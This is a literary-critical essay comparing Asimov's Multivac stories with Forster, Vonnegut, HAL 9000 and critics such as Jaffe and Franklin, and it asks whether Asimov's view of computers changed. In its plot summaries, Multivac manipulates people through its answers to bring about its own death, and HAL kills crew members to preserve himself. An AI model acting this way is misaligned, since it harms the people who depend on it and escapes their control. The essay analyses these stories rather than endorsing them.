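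Noreen's complaint was also old in science fiction. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, describes Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which a central computer holds the real political power and only a few technocrats have meaningful work. Everyone else joins the army or a mob of idlers who pretend to do useless jobs. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is even closer to the 1975 story. A central machine makes all the decisions on Earth and supplies almost every physical need, and people rarely meet because they talk through its sound and picture network. When it breaks down, civilization ends, and a few survivors have to start again.

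The outline is much the same as that of Forster's story, except that Forster's machine fails by itself, while Bakst breaks Multivac on purpose, and Asimov stops before anyone finds out whether civilization will survive. According to Franklin, stories about people who depended too much on machines, or were displaced by them, were commonplace by the 1930s. Asimov, who had read such stories since childhood, could have written another in 1975 without having changed his mind.

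The 17-year gap doesn't settle whether Asimov changed his view, because Multivac doesn't oppress anybody in the four stories from those years. The officials in "The Machine That Won the War" come closest to distrusting the computer, but they doubt its accuracy and don't object to its power. If Asimov was moving gradually toward the view in the 1975 story, his Multivac fiction doesn't show it.

Anxiety about Multivac appears in the first story of the series, "Question", in which a technician is nervous about what Multivac thinks during his coffee break. This counts against the account that the stories move from trust to distrust. In the terms of the title of Chris Pak's 2011 essay, "Computers in Science Fiction: Anxiety and Anticipation", that account gives the early stories all the anticipation and the late ones all the anxiety.

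### The same kind computer, a different public

Another possibility is that Multivac stays benevolent throughout and only people's attitude to it changes. In the 1956 story they hardly think about the computer that looks after them, and in the 1958 story they can't imagine life without it. In the 1975 story many of them resent it, although it is still trying to make them happy. Asimov Reviews describes humanity in that story as chafing under a "benevolent tyranny", though it calls the story minor and "of little interest".

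Asimov gives this account some direct support. When Bakst says that people designed the earliest versions of Multivac to make decisions for the good of the species, Multivac replies that "my self-designs have continued this basic approach", as printed in Creative Computing. So the original purpose has survived countless redesigns with no human checking the result. Multivac might be lying or mistaken, but it has no obvious reason to lie to a man it believes is on its side. Its behavior also fits the claim, since it doesn't imprison or hurt Hines, and it neglects its own defenses to work on human happiness.

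This continuity is a claim about only one story, though, and Multivac has a different history in each. The account doesn't fit the 1958 story well, because by the end Multivac puts its wish to die ahead of four billion people who can't manage without it. It seems fair to say that Multivac was benevolent for fifty years and then broke down under the strain, but that would mean the computer changed, and the account says that only people do. "True Love" fits even less well, since Joe's motives toward Milton are not benevolent by any standard.

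Even where Multivac's motive stays kind, its job becomes much larger. In "Jokester" it answers a question and people have to live with the result, while in the 1975 story it decides who may have children and punishes attacks on itself. If Asimov had given the earlier computer the power to issue work permits, the people in that 1956 story might have resented it too. No two stories give the computer the same power but show different public attitudes, so a reader can't tell whether people have become less grateful or have more to complain about.

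People's attitudes to the computer don't change consistently across the stories either. Organized resistance goes back to the Society for Humanity in 1950, and the public in "Point of View" is friendlier than in the story published six months before it. A narrower claim seems right, that in January 1975 Asimov wrote about people rejecting a computer whose good intentions he didn't question. This is interesting because fictional computers are usually destroyed for meaning harm, but we can't infer much from it about the rest of the series.

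### Oracle or nanny?

The terms "oracle" and "nanny" help to separate the kinds of power that "benevolent" covers. In writing on AI, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. A nanny, as the everyday word suggests, looks after people and keeps them from harm, whether or not they have asked.

In *There Is Yet Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, a chapter of his book *Spoiler Alert*, the literary scholar Aaron Jaffe (2019) says that Multivac combines a huge collection of information about the past with "oracle-like analysis" and prediction of the future. He contrasts it with two familiar types of fictional machine, the robot with a humanlike body and the "glorified space nanny", a computer that is identified with a spaceship and handles the steering and life support. People sometimes cite Jaffe as having called Multivac both an oracle and a space nanny, but he uses the second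 term for a different kind of machine.

The contrast works for the original Multivac, which stays underground while people bring it questions. It works less well for "The Last Question", the story that Jaffe discusses most. The Microvac in the second scene is much like a space nanny. It steers a family's spaceship, and Jerrodd comforts his daughters by saying that it will take care of everything.

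Most of the other stories are easy to sort. Multivac is an oracle in "Question", "Jokester", "Key Item" and "Point of View". It is supposed to be one in "The Machine That Won the War", but the officials quietly replace it. It is most clearly a nanny in "The Life and Times of Multivac". In "Franchise", Multivac asks the questions and then decides an election, so neither word fits well.

In "All the Troubles of the World", Multivac is both a nanny that forecasts crimes and an oracle that answers questions in public booths, and this combination makes it dangerous. Multivac uses a booth to attack itself, and it only has to answer Ben's question because he acts on the answer. Restricting a computer to answering questions therefore provides limited protection if people follow the instructions in its answers.

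In both the 1958 and 1975 stories, someone wrongly assumes that talking is harmless, but the later story reverses the roles. In 1958, Multivac acts on the world through an answer it gives. In 1975, Bakst can't attack Multivac directly, so he treats it as an oracle and asks it a question too big for it to finish answering.

The last scene of "The Last Question" also shows an oracle turning into something else, since AC's final answer is an act. Jaffe reads this scene as a meeting of two extremes, an author who knows everything and an audience that no longer exists. He treats Multivac in general as a stand-in for the author, a "disembodied search engine" that has taken in all there is to read. This describes AC well when it is alone after the end of the universe, but it leaves out much of the 1958 and 1975 stories, which are largely about what the computer does to people.

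Jaffe places Asimov among writers who imagined very long stretches of time, and finds him more hopeful about humanity than H. G. Wells or J. G. Ballard. In Wells's *The Time Machine*, a traveler some 30 million years ahead finds a dark, silent beach with no trace of human knowledge. Asimov goes hundreds of thousands of times further into the future, to a universe with no stars, where something still remembers the question. This supports the idea that Asimov trusted computers in 1956, though it may be better evidence of his faith in accumulated knowledge than of a wish to put a computer in charge.

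The oracle is the version of Multivac that builders of computer systems have borrowed. Jaffe found that WolframAlpha, a website that computes answers to typed questions, returned AC's sentence about insufficient data when asked the question about reversing entropy. He infers that its programmers knew the story, and he must be right.

### Stories that lead to a last line

A third view is that the differences between the stories need little explanation, because Asimov built each one as a separate puzzle leading to a particular ending and gave Multivac whatever powers and feelings that ending needed.

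There are good reasons to think so. All ten stories in the table end on a surprise, a joke or a reversal, and most would lose their point without it. The Sibyl's punch line works only if Multivac is miserable, the coin toss only if it is useless, and the "please" in "Key Item" only if it is touchy. "Key Item" is therefore poor evidence that Asimov expected computers to demand good manners.

This account also explains why publication order helps so little. If the endings came to Asimov in no particular order, the computer's character would change erratically from story to story, as it does in the table. But almost any sequence of stories would fit this account, so it needs a test that it could fail.

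One test is to look for plot elements that recur even though the stories' last lines don't require them. Computers design their own successors or improve themselves in stories from 1950, 1956 and 1975. The people responsible for a computer repeatedly don't understand it well enough to check it. In the stories from 1958, 1968 and July 1975, they treat trouble as a technical fault and somebody then suggests that the computer has feelings, though these stories could have reached their endings in less similar ways.

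Asimov may have been reusing story elements, as such a prolific writer was likely to do. But the elements he kept suggest he found it natural to assume that large computers would outgrow human supervision and that people would still depend on them. He was less consistent about whether this would turn out well, so the stories don't reveal a clear verdict.

"The Life and Times of Multivac" is the hardest of the stories to treat as a puzzle, because it ends with a question that nobody answers. Asimov Reviews says the story has "a bit of a twist at the end" that doesn't help it much. That complaint is reasonable if the twist was the purpose, but it seems more likely that Asimov wanted to leave an argument open.

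The preface in Creative Computing's reprint supports this. It calls science fiction "the literature of change" and in effect presents the story as an experiment on the question of man versus machine. An experiment is more than a setup for a punch line, but it isn't a statement of belief, and this one could turn out differently with a kinder public or a less capable computer.

Asimov Reviews finds the characters in the 1958 story less memorable than its world, and especially its image of a computer "saddled with the dark side of every human being". Asimov added that image to the Sibyl's line, though he never used it as forcefully again.

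### Real computers and paying customers

The remaining explanation lies outside the stories. Computers changed enormously between 1955 and 1975, as did the places where Asimov published, and Multivac may have changed with them.

Multivac's hardware is the feature that best fits the real computers of the period. Computers in the 1940s and 1950s were huge, and Franklin argues that writers therefore imagined huge ones, sometimes with a whole society's computing in a single central machine. He doesn't mention Multivac, but the description fits it exactly. By 1962, according to *Computers*, an introduction from that time, the American market for computers and related equipment was worth nearly $3 billion a year and the industry employed more than 150,000 people. A conference in Washington had drawn about 4,000 delegates.

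Computer networks came after machines like UNIVAC. In a light-hearted list of possible computer records in Creative Computing (1978), Lynn Yarbrough suggests ARPANET, an early network of research computers, as the record holder for most computers tied together. Another article in the volume, condensed from a paper by Robert Johansen, says that computers had become communications media, although most people still thought of them as number crunchers. The Multivac of 1975, which has a hundred linked divisions and no fixed home, is more like these networks than like UNIVAC.

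Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) is the major study of this kind of connection. A review of the book lists her aims as tracing the history of artificial intelligence in science fiction, relating the fiction to the science and technology it drew on, and judging its literary worth. According to ValoreBooks, she covers more than 200 stories and novels from 1930 to 1977, a period that includes nearly all of the Multivac stories. She saw Multivac as the image of the computer that defined its period, much as Asimov's robots had defined theirs.

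The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Warrick, Patricia S* calls Warrick's book "impressively thorough" and says that it concentrates on Asimov. That focus may make him look more central than he was. After the book came out, Warrick and Asimov edited a 1984 anthology of robot and computer stories together, so she wasn't a distant critic by then.

However, the computers of the day limited writers much less than this account supposes. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" appeared in 1946, nine years before the first Multivac story. As Franklin describes it, every home has a computer with a screen and keyboard, connected to central machines that hold all knowledge and recorded programs. People use it to look things up, talk to each other and run their charge accounts. Asimov himself gave people a pocket terminal in "The Last Question", and Forster described a worldwide machine with video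 calls before electronic computers existed.

"Point of View" fits even less well with the idea that Asimov updated Multivac to match real computing. Six months after Multivac became a worldwide network, it is back in one place, with a small city of staff living around it. Asimov more likely made Multivac worldwide in the January story so that Bakst could reason cleverly about networks, and put it in one place in the July story so that the father could work near home.

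Changes in the market explain the tone of the later stories rather well. Asimov wrote full time from 1958, so for most of the series he depended on what editors would buy. He wrote about a clever boy for a scouting magazine, a Valentine's Day romance for an airline magazine, and a debate about freedom for a newspaper that wanted to be taken seriously. But the two early stories that differ most, "The Last Question" and "All the Troubles of the World", both went to science-fiction magazines within a year and a half. Their readers can't have differed enough to explain why the computer saves the universe in one and wants to die in the other.

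A change in the public's mood doesn't seem to explain it either. For an article in Creative Computing, Ronald Anderson and Marilyn Freimuth gathered nearly 300 cartoons about computers, including every one that six magazines published at five-year intervals from 1952 to 1972. The largest group showed computers spreading into daily life. Others showed them as useful tools, as servants turned masters, or as machines that people might unplug on a whim. Anderson and Freimuth found positive and negative feelings together, probably often in the same person, and don't report a shift from one to the other.

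One example is a *Punch* cartoon from June 1957, ten months before "All the Troubles of the World", in which two tired engineers report that a computer needs a psychiatrist. The idea of a mentally troubled computer therefore existed as a joke before Asimov used it seriously. Nothing in the actual computers of the time suggested it, since they had physical faults such as overheating and failed tubes, not emotional reactions to what people told them.

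In 1958 Asimov assumed that a computer would get tired of sin, an idea that no trend in hardware would have given him. The joke in a 1973 spoof by Kenneth Majer and Michael Flanigan relies on the fact that computers don't. Their mock research paper, which Creative Computing reprinted, describes CONFESS, a computer program that hears Catholic confessions and prints out the penance. They report that the program processed 243 confessions in 517 minutes without a breakdown, while priests needed a rest of 12.3 minutes every hour and a half.

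### The link to HAL 9000

In the 2013 edition of his *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, Don D'Ammassa calls Multivac the direct ancestor of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). He is probably right that the two are related. Each is a single talking computer that people rely on completely, and each turns against its assigned work for reasons that sound more psychological than mechanical.

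HAL most closely resembles the Multivac of 1958, because both face a conflict involving their duties. Multivac wants to die but has to report the danger truthfully. HAL has to be accurate but must also hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Franklin says the conflict between HAL's logical nature and a programmed lie drives him psychotic. Multivac copes much better and keeps issuing correct probabilities while it plots.

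HAL and Multivac differ in scale and in the harm they intend. *Manacle-Forged Minds*, an article on computers in science fiction, describes HAL as "all but human" and responsible for the day-to-day running of a voyage with a crew of five, three of them in hibernation. Multivac manages a planet. HAL kills people to save himself and the mission, while Multivac would have ruined people by killing itself. Jaffe distinguishes Multivac from a ship's nanny, which is what HAL is, so in that respect the Microvac in "The Last Question" is a better candidate for HAL's ancestor.

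The word "direct" is harder to defend, because resemblance doesn't show that Arthur C. Clarke or Stanley Kubrick, who created HAL, had Multivac in mind. Many other stories could have influenced them. Franklin mentions a 1909 story by Ambrose Bierce in which a chess-playing machine murders its inventor. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published two years before HAL appeared, a computer gains control over people, and in 1967 Harlan Ellison wrote about a computer that kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

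This run of hostile computers came in the middle of Asimov's long gap, and he didn't join it. His Multivac story of 1968, the year HAL appeared, was the good-natured "Key Item". If he was following a fashion in 1975, he did so late and without the hostility that had made it popular.

By then, *2001* may even have influenced Asimov in turn. He had seen HAL kill people and had objected to it in 1969. In the film's best-known scene, an astronaut disconnects HAL piece by piece while the computer fades. In 1975, Asimov had a man walk up to Multivac, pull apart a joint and listen to the sound die away. He could have thought of this without the film, since a technician cuts off Multivac by hand in "Question". But the later scene is closer to HAL's disconnection than to anything in the earlier Multivac stories, although Multivac has not harmed the man who disconnects it.
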